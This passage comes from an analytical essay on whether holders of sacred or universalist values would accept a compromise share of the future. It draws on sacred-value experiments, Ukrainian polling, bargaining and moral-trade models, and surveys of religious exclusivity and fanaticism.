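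Delay also requires that someone can reopen the settlement. If powerful AI systems enforced a division permanently, as in the lock-in agreements that Forethought discusses, a movement could not tell its followers that the rest would come in time, so it would have to value the part it received for its own sake.

Apologies cost no money but can still be hard to give. Israel was in desperate need of money after 1948 but refused to ask West Germany for compensation until Germany had publicly acknowledged the murder of the Jews. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer did so in September 1951. Atran and Axelrod call his words half-hearted, but they were enough to start reconciliation. When Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, seemed to apologise to Iran in 2000, she also said that unelected officials controlled its army and courts, which Iran's leaders took as a call for a coup. A concession may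 also violate the giver's own sacred values. France could please many Muslims by allowing headscarves in its state schools, but many French people see the ban as a defence of equality.

These cases show that reinterpretation is possible, but they don't show how often it succeeds, because Atran and Axelrod chose them to illustrate their advice and most are successes. The interviews have a similar weakness, since leaders who wanted to seem reasonable to American researchers had little to lose by describing a compromise that nobody was offering them.

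### Classrooms and wars

The laboratory and field studies seem to conflict. Baron and Leshner's students gave up some of their absolutes after a few minutes' thought, while Palestinians and settlers with sacred values became angrier when someone improved the offer. Part of the difference is whom the researchers studied. A student who calls lead pipes unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits" may never have thought about it before, whereas a refugee who says the same about the right of return has probably heard the question argued since childhood. The questionnaires pick up many absolutes that are only first reactions, and these are likely the ones that bend.

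The two groups also faced different kinds of trade. The field experiments offered money or comfort for something sacred. In the laboratory, most of the exceptions people found involved trading one sacred value for another, which is also how Ben-Gurion and Lincoln justified theirs. A person can put a holy city and national survival above any amount of money and still weigh them against each other. In the lexical ordering described earlier, several goods share the top rank, and people trade among them at finite rates. Students also respond to gestures. *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation* reports that people who attached moral significance to what was at stake conceded more to a counterpart with a sad face and less to one with an angry face.

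Polls in Ukraine can test whether absolute claims bend across a whole population at war. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) regularly asks whether Ukraine should give up territory to achieve peace quickly and keep its independence. The other option, as worded in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions to Russia*, is to refuse under any circumstances, even if the war drags on and threatens that independence. Until May 2023 only 8–10% accepted concessions. By May 2024 the figure was 32%, according to Bukvy's *1 in 3 Ukrainians say they can accept territorial concessions*. This fits the idea that refusal weakens as the harm it brings becomes clear. But 58% still refused in October 2024, and 54% a year later.

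The terms of a loss also matter. UNN's *More than half of Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions to Russia* reports a later KIIS poll in which 53% rejected any concession and 33% accepted some, while 39% would accept a freeze of the front line without official recognition of Russian rule. *KIIS* (2025), a report in Euromaidan Press, adds that opposition was strongest to official recognition and to handing over cities that Ukraine still held. Some people apparently would accept losing land if their government did not formally give it up.

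Early in 2026, 52% of Ukrainians said that handing over the Donbas, the eastern region at the centre of the fighting, in return for security guarantees was completely unacceptable (Novinite, *52% of Ukrainians Reject Giving Up Donbas, 40% Open to Concessions*). Yet in March, 61% said they would back a peace deal with territorial concessions if it came with European Union membership by 2027, security guarantees and reconstruction (bne IntelliNews, *Majority of Ukrainians back peace deal with territorial concessions if framed positively*, 2026). If both samples represent the country, at least 13% of Ukrainians must have changed their minds within weeks or answered differently because the question was different.

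Reconstruction money did not sink the deal, though the experiments with settlers and refugees suggest that it might have. But the published figures do not separate people who hold the land sacred from everyone else, so the offer may have angered those people while persuading many others. Security guarantees also make the land that Ukraine keeps safer, and therefore more valuable.

### What a refusal reveals

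Politicians have a good reason to deny that they would ever compromise. In another study in Tetlock's chapter, students who were pro-choice, pro-life or undecided on abortion judged politicians, some of whom denied that the issue involved any trade-off while others acknowledged one and explained how they had resolved it. The more complex a politician's account of the trade-off, the less their own side trusted and respected them, which Tetlock calls the "traitor" effect. The other side gave politicians little credit for acknowledging a trade-off, and only the deeply undecided liked them better for it. So leaders who privately value partial implementation may have to say in public that it is worth nothing, and their followers may do the same among friends.

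Absolute claims can also be useful to the person making them. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* notes that such claims spare people from having to weigh one thing against another, much as someone who never drinks does not have to ask whether they have had enough.

Making an absolute claim can bring a larger share in a negotiation. Suppose two parties would otherwise draw lots at even odds, and one would accept any share above 25%, the threshold for the theory in Lloyd's example. The other needs only half, but it may ask for nearly three quarters by insisting that its cause requires that much. If both sides bluff this way, their demands add up to more than the whole, and they may end up with a lottery that neither wanted.

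Bluffing cannot explain every absolute claim. Respondents to an anonymous survey gain nothing by bluffing, and people who die for a cause are not holding out for a better offer in any ordinary sense. Atran and Axelrod object to the explanation that a martyr was bargaining for eternal glory, because such explanations can be fitted to any behaviour after the event and predict nothing.

Even a sincere refusal of money tells us little about whether the person would accept a partial settlement. The Lakota Sioux, many of them very poor, have turned down hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the United States took in 1877. They say their claim to the land is a claim to their identity as a people. But in the 1980s many of them supported Senator Bill Bradley's unsuccessful bill to return only some of the federal land in the hills, leaving out Mount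 Rushmore and private property.

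## The reply that each side can get what it cares about most

Senator Bradley's bill left out the parts of the Black Hills that other Americans would have fought hardest to keep, rather than offering the Lakota a fixed percentage of the land. A sure split that gives each principal a fraction of everything ignores such differences in what each side cares about most. People can instead divide a dispute by subject or by place, and someone who gains little from 40% of everything may gain a lot from all of what they care about most.

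### Deals that use the differences

Tomasik imagines a contest in which deep ecologists and animal welfarists each have an even chance of being the first to control an artificial general intelligence, and the winner can impose its values everywhere. Victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each side. The welfarists could instead offer to remove only 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They would keep some of every species and replace some animals with lifelike robots or simulations that do not suffer. If the ecologists find this about 60% as good as total victory, each side gets 60 for certain.

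Tomasik chose these numbers for illustration, but they show that the deal depends on one side's gain not always being the other's loss, since two 60s add up to more than 100. The ecologists care about variety and large animals, while the welfarists care about how many animals suffer, so removing the termites is a small loss for the ecologists and a large gain for the welfarists.

Such a deal can also benefit both sides when one is stronger. Tomasik supposes that when the welfarists get a utility of A, the ecologists can get up to 100 − A²/100. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning a fight, fighting gives them an expected utility of 80 and the welfarists 20. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting, gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34.

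The room for a deal depends on what the ecologists want. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Ned Hettinger, who thinks respecting nature includes respecting its "painful killings for the purpose of life support". The philosopher Daniel Dennett was glad to have predators in his woods and said that "robot beasties" would satisfy him less. If every ecologist felt this way, the robots would add little. The deal also leaves 40% of the suffering animals in place, so it offers nothing to a welfarist who thinks one suffering animal is as bad as a billion.

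Sometimes one use of the resources can serve both sides. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought call this a hybrid good, and their example is a society that is both blissful and wise. Suppose such a society achieves 90% of the bliss of a society devoted only to bliss, and 90% of the wisdom of one devoted only to wisdom. It can cover the whole territory, so people who want everyone to live blissfully get 90% of their ideal everywhere. An equal split would give them a perfect society in half the territory, which may be worth very little to them. Each side does better with the hybrid than with an even-odds lottery if it considers the hybrid more than half as good as its own ideal.

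A hybrid good can also change each side's share of the resources. Tomasik imagines two agents, one that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and another that wants the same for staples. The paperclip maker is twice as powerful, so if resources were divided by power, the staple maker would get a third. If the staple maker can design a staple with room for paperclips inside, it can offer to include some in return for more than a third.

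People can also gain by cooperating on something they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Suppose each person values a galaxy of their own copies at 1 and a galaxy of the shared good, whoever owns it, at 0.001. Acting alone, each person chooses the copies. If all million agree to choose the shared good, each gets 1,000. This helps universalists only if there is something that they and their rivals both want everywhere.

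### Near places and distant ones

Forethought also suggests dividing space according to which parts each group cares about. People with common-sense values could have the Milky Way, and total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, could have every other galaxy within reach. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of environmentalists keeping the Earth while utilitarians spread joy elsewhere.

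*Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, puts numbers on this kind of exchange. Its author contrasts "mundane" values, such as raising children, with "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. A modest amount of resources close to home satisfies mundane values. Exotic values grow with resources, wherever those are. Let x be the fraction of nearby resources that goes to exotic values, and y the fraction of distant resources. The utilities are:

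- mundane: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)
- exotic: x + 100y

If the two sides divide everything equally, x and y are both 0.5 and each side gets 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If mundane values get everything nearby and exotic values get everything distant, x is 0, y is 1 and each side gets 100. Total victory would be worth 101, so a lottery that gives each side an even chance of it is worth 50.5, the same as the equal split, because each side's utility is linear. The exchange is worth almost twice as much as either.

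The gain depends on how strongly each side prefers its favourite part. If each side values that part r times as much as the other part, the exchange gives each side r/(r + 1) of the value of total victory. That is 0.99 when r is 100, 0.8 when r is 4, and 0.5 when r is 1, which is no better than the lottery.

The essay's author doubts that the arrangement will come about, and puts the chance at about 5%. That figure comes from multiplying four guesses:

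- 75% that resources will go to whoever values them most
- 50% that mundane and exotic values will have comparable influence when the division happens
- 45% that they will still want different resources by then
- 30% that the division will last

The 45% is the author's credence in resource compatibility, on which the reply depends. One reason it is not higher is that people with ordinary tastes might tell their AI systems to make as much money as possible, and the systems might then compete for distant galaxies that the people themselves never wanted. (Reflection and wealth might also change what people want.)

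Concern for rank could have the same effect, since someone who wants to outdo a neighbour may try to claim distant stars. The author replies that people show off with expensive things rather than large ones, and that nearby resources would be the expensive ones because they are scarce. The author adds that both sides would gain by agreeing not to race, as two governments might by agreeing to limit weapons. This second reply assumes that neither side would gain on the other by racing, but a party that expects to overtake its rival has less reason to agree.

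The exchange does less for universalists than these numbers suggest. It works because the mundane side hardly cares what happens far away. Someone who thinks idolatry is wrong everywhere cares a great deal about that. The author proposes "firewalls" to keep information about the outer regions from reaching the inner ones. These would help people distressed by knowing how others live, but would not answer the objection that others should not live that way at all.

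### Two rules for everyone

A different kind of deal can satisfy people who insist that a rule must hold everywhere. Suppose there are two equally strong movements. The vegetarians want to ban meat everywhere and let shops open every day. The sabbath-keepers want to close shops everywhere on their holy day and let people eat meat. Neither movement values winning a rule unless it holds worldwide. The vegetarians give the meat rule a weight of 0.8 and the shop rule 0.2, and the sabbath-keepers do the opposite.

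If the two movements split the territory, each sets both rules in its own half. No rule then holds everywhere, so the split is worth 0 to both. An even lottery is worth 0.5 to each. But they could agree to ban meat everywhere and close shops everywhere on the holy day. This deal is worth 0.8 to each, because each wins its main rule completely and loses only its minor one. Both prefer it to the lottery, even though neither values a share of the territory.

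The calculation is the same as for the two governments that can each lead in the contest they care about most. Ord (2015) explains in *Moral Trade* that people with directly opposed views on one issue can still make a deal that both think improves the world, unless they are directly opposed on everything. The vegetarians and the sabbath-keepers disagree about both rules, but their different priorities are enough to make such a deal possible.

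The package is better than the lottery for both movements unless one of them has more than an 80% chance of winning. If the vegetarians have a 90% chance, they will turn the package down, because the lottery is worth 0.9 to them and the package only 0.8. Both movements can still do better than that lottery by drawing lots between the package and a complete victory for the vegetarians. With a 30% chance of the package and a 70% chance of complete victory, the vegetarians get 0.94 instead of 0.9, and the sabbath-keepers get 0.24 instead of 0.1.

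Real disputes usually involve more issues and less tidy weights. In the Adjusted Winner procedure for such cases, two sides each spread 100 points over the things they disagree about. NYU's *Adjusted Winner* explains that each item first goes to the side that gives it more points, and then items or parts of items change hands. In one example, Carol receives five sixths of a retirement account, which leaves her and Bob with 56.67 points each. In *Camp David*, Brams and Togman (1996) use the 1978 agreement between Egypt and Israel to show how negotiators could apply the procedure. Adjusted Winner guarantees each side at least 50 points, which is what an even lottery for everything would give on average.

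Two sides can share the chance of deciding a rule even if the rule must hold everywhere. Suppose each movement divides 100 points between two rules according to how much it cares about them. The vegetarians give 60 to meat and 40 to shops, and the sabbath-keepers give 20 to meat and 80 to shops. If each movement decides the rule it cares about most, the vegetarians get 60 points and the sabbath-keepers get 80. Giving the vegetarians a one-in-six chance of deciding the rule about shops as well would bring both to an expected 67. The method depends on honest answers, because a movement could get more by misstating how much it cares about each rule.

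The procedure also assumes that the value of winning two rules is the sum of their separate values, but a movement may place a bonus on winning everything. If 30% of the total value comes only with complete victory, the package is worth 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, which is still better than an even lottery. The lottery is better once the bonus exceeds 37.5%. Qutb would probably have refused to treat God's law as a list of separate rules, and the package may be worth nothing to someone like that.

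The table shows what each arrangement is worth to the vegetarians and the sabbath-keepers, in that order. In the last column, both movements care most about meat, and the package settles that issue in the vegetarians' favor.

| Arrangement | Opposite priorities | Opposite priorities, with a bonus of 0.3 for winning everything | Same priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal territorial split | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
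| Even lottery for everything | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Package | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.56 and 0.56 | 0.8 and 0.2 |

Package deals are common in politics. Ord mentions an independent senator who holds the balance of power and supports several government bills in return for the one policy the senator cares about most. Dutch parties made a similar deal over general suffrage and state money for religious schools. According to 1914-1918-online's *Domestic Politics and Neutrality (The Netherlands)*, Pieter Cort van der Linden formed a cabinet tied to no party to resolve both disputes. By 1917, according to the Electoral Reform Society, the Catholics and Protestants had won funding for their schools and the Socialists had won support for universal male suffrage.

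Both Dutch rules applied to the whole country, so neither side had to settle for a few provinces. But paying for Catholic schools did not force anyone to attend them. The settlement shows that parties can trade one national rule for another, but it is weaker evidence that people would agree to live under a rule they think wicked.

Under a territorial split, the vegetarians could keep their shops open in their own half, but the package leaves them nowhere to do so. A package can also require people to do something they think forbidden, and Ord points out that people will not make such trades. If the sabbath-keepers' rule required everyone to attend worship that the vegetarians considered idolatrous, a weight of 0.2 would badly understate the problem. Even voting for the other movement's rule might feel like taking part in a wrong, as signing a treaty that permitted slavery would have felt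 to a Quaker.

Packages have an advantage over payments, because people who refuse money for something sacred will sometimes trade it for another sacred thing. For example, a vegetarian who would refuse money to give way on shops might do so to save billions of animals.

People who belong to neither movement may do worst of all. Someone who enjoys steak and likes to shop on the holy day loses both everywhere, despite having had no part in the bargain. Forethought has this worry about majority rule, where a majority could ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly.

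### Where priorities coincide

In Forethought's example of a dispute without a good package, Annie and Bob both think worship matters most but disagree about which deity to worship. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie can gain more from a deal with Claudia, who might accept Annie's worship in return for a protected forest, than from a deal with Bob, though she seems to have more in common with him. No act of worship serves both Annie's god and Bob's. If Annie and Bob each want the whole world to worship their god and see no value in less, a split is worth 0 to both and an even lottery is worth 0.5, as in the table's last column.

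A single holy place can create the same problem. *Stratified Utopia* concedes this about Jerusalem, where some people long to see the Jewish Temple stand again on its old site and others would grieve to lose the Al-Aqsa Mosque, which is there now.

Forethought also thinks that gains from trade are especially unlikely between values that are linear in resources and care about the far future as much as the present. Linear values can still gain from trade in some cases, as in the near-and-far example, where both utilities are linear. They can also want different materials. In another of Tomasik's examples, the paperclip makers want planets with iron and carbon, and a group that wants flourishing simulated minds needs stars for energy, so they can swap. Trade is difficult when both sides want the same matter for uses that have nothing in common, because the best use by one side's standards is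 usually close to worthless by the other's.

Even then, the values are linear, so the lottery is no better than the split, and the reply can fail without giving anyone a reason to gamble. The lottery is better only if, as with Annie and Bob, getting part of what one wants is also worth less than a proportional share of the whole.

Bargaining over what people care about most can invite threats. Forethought imagines that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whatever Bob does, he will think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Universalists are especially vulnerable because cruelty anywhere is a loss to them, and anyone who controls some territory can threaten it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that advanced AI could make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help both sides trust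 a deal, but they are not sure that a legal system could reliably prevent threats.

Some ideals may also be disasters by other people's standards. A reader commenting on *Stratified Utopia* complained that it skipped the hardest case, in which people's utopias are "mutually net negative". One person may see the natural world as a pit of suffering, and another may think that life in an environment run entirely by AI would be torture. The reader thought that such people could not compromise. On the straight-line formula, however, mutual dislike does not make a split worse than a lottery. People with exactly opposite aims would still gain nothing from a deal.

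The author replied that people who hate the suffering in nature usually count suffering wherever it happens, so they should care far more about distant galaxies than about the Earth and could leave the Earth to those who love it. The author admitted having no good answer for someone who cared only about whether any suffering existed on Earth, but thought such people were rare. The reader was unconvinced and replied that some people do want to end the suffering in wild nature, citing Brian Tomasik, and that others think nature has value in itself.

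Tomasik's own essay supports the author on this point. He has serious reservations about colonising space, but says he is willing to let others pursue it because they care about it so much. He hopes they will keep safeguards against future suffering in return.

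## How many people hold universalist or absolute values

Part of the argument over *Stratified Utopia* was about whether people who cannot accept a compromise are rare. A survey could test this by asking people to choose between having a tenth of the world run by their values for certain and a one-in-ten chance of having all of it run by them, otherwise none. Anyone who follows expected utility theory and picks the gamble values a tenth of the world at less than a tenth of the whole, so their values gain little from a part of that size.

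A good survey would repeat the question for other shares, since someone who would gamble rather than accept 10% may refuse to gamble when offered 60%. It would also need a version at even odds, because people often treat small chances as larger than they are, which could make a one-in-ten gamble attractive to someone with ordinary values. A question without a gamble, such as how much of your ideal you could achieve with half the world, would help separate what people want from how much they enjoy risk. The survey would also have to explain how the winner would treat the losers, because someone who expects to keep their own church whoever wins has less to lose by gambling.

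No major survey seems to have measured how many people hold universalist or absolute values. The nearest ones ask what would be fair or good for everyone. *Aligned with who* describes a survey that asked 1,000 people in the United States which values should guide smarter-than-human AI assistants, government advisors and robots. Their favourite instruction was to think through many possible outcomes and take the action with the best result for society. Asking a wide range of people what they prefer tied for second with doing what the AI's users would do if they had a very long time to think. Following the users' own values came next, and following the company's wishes came last. So respondents showed little enthusiasm for letting whoever controls the AI impose their values. But a devout respondent may believe that the best result for society is one in which everybody shares their faith, so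 many universalists could have favoured the most popular instruction.

Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports on a Blue Rose Research poll that asked 12,000 Americans who should own robots and AI systems. A plurality chose an equal share for every citizen. The question was about a guaranteed split of ownership, though, and people can want an equal income from AI and also want one set of laws for everybody.

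*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compares two rules for choosing between options that groups value differently. One adds the groups' utilities, and the other multiplies them, as the Nash bargaining solution does. The data include what people in different countries want a self-driving car to do in an unavoidable accident. When the preferences of Italy, Colombia, the United Arab Emirates, Panama and Slovenia are combined, adding favours saving the larger number and multiplying favours saving humans over other species. The choice of rule can therefore change the outcome even when nobody disputes what each group wants. But both rules are for an outsider settling a disagreement, and they don't show whether any of the groups would rather gamble on getting its own way.

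That leaves indirect measures. Most of them concern religion.

### One true religion

The World Values Survey (2024) includes a standard question about religious exclusivity. It asks people whether they strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree with the statement "The only acceptable religion is my religion" (QoG data archive, University of Gothenburg, *The only acceptable religion is my religion*). The latest wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and covered 64 countries (Religion Unplugged, *What The World Values Survey Reveals About Global Belief In God*).

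Answers differ widely between countries. In Morocco, nine in ten people agreed, most of them strongly. In the World Values Survey (2023), about one in five people agreed in Chile and one in ten in Germany.

| Country and date | Respondents | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco, 2021 | 1,200 | 60.6% | 29.8% | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| Chile, 2018 | 1,000 | 4.4% | 16.9% | 48.9% | 23.2% |
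| Germany, 2017–18 | 1,528 | 3.8% | 6.4% | 28.4% | 56.5% |

From the same wave, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports agreement of over 50% in Iran and over 90% in Pakistan.

"Acceptable" here could mean acceptable to God, right for me and my children, or something the law should allow. A Moroccan who agrees may not object to Lutherans in Norway. Beliefs about salvation are just as common and have even less to do with politics. Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims*, a 2013 report on Muslims in 39 countries, found that in all but a handful of those countries a majority thought Islam was the one true faith leading to eternal life. Someone can hold that belief and be one of Nozick's missionary utopians, for whom a small secure share can be worth a lot.

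### From belief to law

Fewer people go further and want the state to enforce a religion. For *The World's Muslims*, researchers interviewed more than 38,000 people face to face and asked whether sharia, or Islamic law, should be the official law of their country. Across the countries in each region, the median share of Muslims who said yes was 84% in South Asia, 74% in the Middle East and North Africa, 18% in southern and eastern Europe and 12% in Central Asia. But in every region where the researchers asked supporters of sharia whether it should apply only to Muslims, a median of at least 51% said it should.

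Egypt was an exception, with 74% of Muslims wanting sharia as the law of the land and 55% wanting it to apply to people of all faiths. Wanting sharia for everyone is much closer to a universalist value than the answers to the question about acceptable religions, because it means binding people who don't share one's beliefs.

Even so, that 55% could include at least three kinds of people. The first wants Egypt to live under God's law and has no opinion about other countries. Egypt has a little over 1% of the world's population, so a guaranteed tenth of the world would be more than this person needs. The second wants God's law everywhere and values each additional country equally, so they would be indifferent between a guaranteed tenth of the world and a one-in-ten chance of all of it. The third sees no value in God's law anywhere until it holds everywhere, so they would prefer the one-in-ten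 chance. All three would give Pew's interviewer the same answer, but only the third has convex utility.

Pew Research Center's *Comparing Levels of Religious Nationalism Around the World* (2025) sets a higher bar. Pew surveyed nearly 55,000 people between January and May 2024, and asked the full set of questions in 35 countries. It counted people as religious nationalists if they followed the country's historically predominant religion and also held all of these views:

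- belonging to that religion is very important to being truly part of the nation
- it is very important that the national leader shares their religious beliefs
- the religion's sacred text should have at least a fair amount of influence on the country's laws (in the United States, at least "some")
- when the text conflicts with the will of the people, the text should have more influence

Under 1% of adults in Germany and Sweden met all four conditions, compared with 32% in Kenya, 38% in Malaysia, 45% in Bangladesh and 46% in Indonesia. Religious nationalists were not a majority in any country surveyed. They made up 1% or less of the public in nine of the 18 high-income countries, and less than 10% in all 18.

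Many more people meet each condition separately than meet all of them together. Pew Research Center also found that majorities in most middle-income countries want the sacred text to have a great deal or a fair amount of influence on the law. Meeting all the conditions is a better guide to who would override other people's wishes than meeting just one.

But religious nationalism concerns a single country. A Buddhist who wants Sri Lanka to be Buddhist need not want the same for Peru, and a division of the world that left Sri Lanka to such people would give them all they asked for, though their neighbours of other faiths would lose out. If the dispute were about Sri Lanka alone, the same people might well consider half the island a poor result. So these figures may greatly overstate how many people would gamble on getting the whole world rather than accept a share of it.

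They also miss some universalists. Pew's index covers only a country's predominant religion, so it cannot count a Christian in Indonesia or a communist in Greece, however universal their aims. None of these questions identify people who think that torture, or eating meat, is wrong everywhere and that every government should ban it. Adding up religious answers gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of universalists.

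### One country, many percentages

The United States has the most detailed data, and the results depend heavily on the wording of the questions. The Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI) interviewed 22,111 American adults online between February and December 2025. Based on their answers to five statements, its *Mapping Christian Nationalism Across the 50 States* (2026) classes 11% as adherents of Christian nationalism, 21% as sympathisers, 37% as sceptics and 27% as rejecters. PRRI's *Christian Nationalism Presentation 2025* (2026) gives the share who agreed with each statement, the most sweeping of which is "God has called Christians to exercise dominion over all areas of American society".

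| What the person supports or is | Survey | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Religious nationalist on all four of Pew's conditions | Pew Research Center, 2024 | 6% |
| Adherent of Christian nationalism | PRRI, 2025 | 11% |
| Government should make Christianity the official religion | Pew Research Center, 2024 | 13% |
| God has called Christians to dominion over American society | PRRI, 2025 | 23% |
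| Government should declare America a Christian nation | PRRI, 2025 | 30% |
| Laws should be based on Christian values | PRRI, 2025 | 43% |

Between about 6% and 40% of Americans want Christianity to have a special place in government, depending on the question. More than twice as many would declare the country a Christian nation as would give it an official religion, though many people may hear the first as a description of its history. Even among people who meet Pew's strict definition, only 53% want Christianity to be the official religion, while 40% want the government to promote Christian values without going that far.

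Agreement with the "dominion" statement is just as hard to interpret. Some people who agree want Christians to run the courts, while others may mean only that Christians should live by their faith at work as well as in church. The statement is also about American society, so agreeing with it is not evidence of a wish to govern other societies.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Studies of protected values don't give a population figure either. Baron and Leshner's students objected absolutely to about seven of the thirteen actions on average, but there were only 50 students. Absolutists were common in the 2007 experiments on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but the researchers recruited from groups whose lives the conflict dominates. The studies suggest that most people hold a protected value about something. Few of these values concern how the whole world should be run.

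Lim and Baron's questionnaire comes closest to measuring the shape of the curve. Among students with a protected value, 83% saw an obligation to try to stop the action, and 64% did not agree that it was worse if twice as many people did it. At least 47% must therefore have given both answers (83 + 64 − 100), a combination that resembles the view that one violation anywhere is as bad as many. The corresponding minimum is 8% among those who opposed the same actions without holding a protected value.

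That is a large difference, but it rests on the same doubtful question about numbers. Nobody asked the students whether a world with half as many violations would be half as good.

### An estimate of fanaticism

Althaus and colleagues estimate in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6–12% of humanity, are ideological fanatics. They treat support for ideological violence as the best sign of fanaticism, because people who endorse it usually have to be sure of their cause and hate its enemies. They give rough figures for four movements, mostly from surveys that are ten to twenty years old.

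| Movement | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Christian fundamentalism | 200–250 million | About 50 million Americans who agreed with the dominion statement in 2023, and about 100 million Africans who may think violence against civilians in defence of Christianity is sometimes or often justified (extrapolated from a 2008–09 survey in 19 countries) |
| Radical Islam | About 400 million | About 350 million Muslims who support the death penalty for leaving Islam, and about 150 million who think suicide bombing in its defence is sometimes or often justified |
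| Extreme ethno-nationalism | 50–400 million | Very little usable data |
| Radical communism | 5–50 million | A guess that 5–25% of the Chinese Communist Party's 100 million members are true believers |

The four estimates add up to between 655 million and 1.1 billion, before a reduction for people who belong to more than one group. Gallup data from 2008–2010, cited as a check, imply that about 760 million adults think it is sometimes justified for individuals or small groups to target and kill civilians. The two totals are similar in size, but they may not count the same people. Someone without a fanatical ideology might answer yes while thinking of resistance to an occupying army.

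Althaus and colleagues call their estimate highly uncertain and say it depends heavily on where one draws the line. It also departs from their own test, since the dominion statement doesn't mention violence. In PRRI's 2025 survey, only 30% of adherents of Christian nationalism, or about 3% of all American adults, agreed that true patriots may have to resort to violence to save the country. The estimate counts about 20% of American adults. Althaus and colleagues consider even the statement about patriots too ambiguous to use, since people may have been thinking of a war. For Muslims, counting only support for suicide bombing would give about 150 million instead of 400 million.

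Support for violence also has weaknesses as a measure. People may endorse it in a survey without meaning to do anything, or hide their support from an interviewer, as Althaus and colleagues point out. Support also changes with events. According to PRRI, between 38% and 43% of Christian nationalism adherents agreed with the statement about patriots while Joe Biden was president, compared with 32% after Donald Trump's re-election. Their religious aims presumably stayed the same while power changed hands, so the answers partly measure frustration.

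For the choice between a split and a lottery, the bigger problem is that approval of violence is a poor measure of universalism. *The World's Muslims* found no consistent link between wanting sharia as the law and approving of violence. In three of the 15 countries with enough data, supporters of sharia were significantly more likely to think violence could be justified, and in Bangladesh they were significantly less likely to. A count based on violence therefore leaves out most peaceful universalists. It also includes ethno-nationalists, who need not be universalists. Without the ethno-nationalists, the other three estimates add up to 605–700 million before any allowance for overlap.

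The total does not measure how many of these people would turn down a secure share for a chance of everything, so it may not be a good estimate, even a rough one, of how many would be difficult partners in any agreement.

### Who wants a hell

Althaus and colleagues also ran their own survey about punishment. They recruited 3,082 adults online in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept 1,084 for the analysis. One statement was that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Two others were about building a system that makes people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever.

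Many people will agree with a statement like that without much thought, so the researchers looked for consistent answers. They counted only respondents who agreed with the statement, chose "Forever" when asked separately how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said at least 1% of humanity deserves this. For the statement about creating hell, 11–14% met all three conditions in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19–25% did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The other two statements gave broadly similar results.

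More than half of all participants thought that at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserved unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the figure at 7% or higher.

The extra conditions greatly reduced the share of respondents who qualified. In Pakistan, 51% wanted to create hell, 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met the last condition as well. Agreement with the statement alone was 18–20% in the British and American samples and 51–57% in the other four countries, but counting only consistent answers narrows this gap considerably.

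The researchers excluded nearly two thirds of the people they had recruited. Participants had to pass two attention checks, report answering honestly and give a plausible age. The researchers also excluded anyone whose estimates of the share of humanity that deserves an extremely happy life and the share that deserves eternal pain added up to more than 110%. These rules are sensible because careless answers can easily distort estimates of how common a rare opinion is. The results changed little under looser and stricter rules, although the 748 people left under the strictest rules were slightly less punitive.

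But the people who remained may not resemble their compatriots. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample passed. If the six samples were about the same size, fewer than 70 Pakistanis remained, and 10.5% of them is about seven people. The recruits came from paid online panels, which are not representative. Atheists and agnostics made up 39% of one American panel and about 14% of another. The panel companies also differed by country, which may explain part of the gap between British and American answers and those from the other countries.

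The survey also asked about views closer to universalism. People who wanted hell created were more likely to agree that "Society should make sure my core beliefs or principles are always adhered to", whether or not others agree (a correlation of 0.37). Wanting hell created also correlated with scores on a sadism scale (0.25), so some of these people may enjoy the thought of others suffering.

Even taken at face value, a wish for eternal punishment doesn't mean that someone finds partial implementation worthless. Someone who wants every evil person to suffer may think that punishing half of them is half as good as punishing them all. These answers matter more for everyone else, because they are evidence about how terrible a region could become if such people ran it.

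### Counting influence instead of heads

These figures give each person equal weight, and they would change if shares of the future followed present power instead. Althaus and colleagues consider Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan to be authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. Together these states have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output, while liberal democracies have about 75% of the output. A lottery weighted by output would give the three regimes a combined chance of 1 in 200.

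Many people who live under a fanatical government don't share its views, so the population of such states is a poor guide to support for those views. Just over half of Iranians, for example, thought only their own religion was acceptable, compared with more than 90% of Pakistanis, whose country is not one of the three.

Weighting by wealth reduces the influence of religious nationalists in general, since they are much more common in poorer countries. It also changes where that influence lies. Indonesia has perhaps 90 million religious nationalists by Pew's definition and the United States about 16 million. But Indonesia's economy is worth about $1.4 trillion and the American one about $28 trillion. If religious nationalists earned the average income in each country, those in Indonesia would account for about $0.6 trillion of output and those in the United States for about $1.7 trillion. (The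 real figures are probably lower, because in many countries people with less education are more likely to be religious nationalists.)

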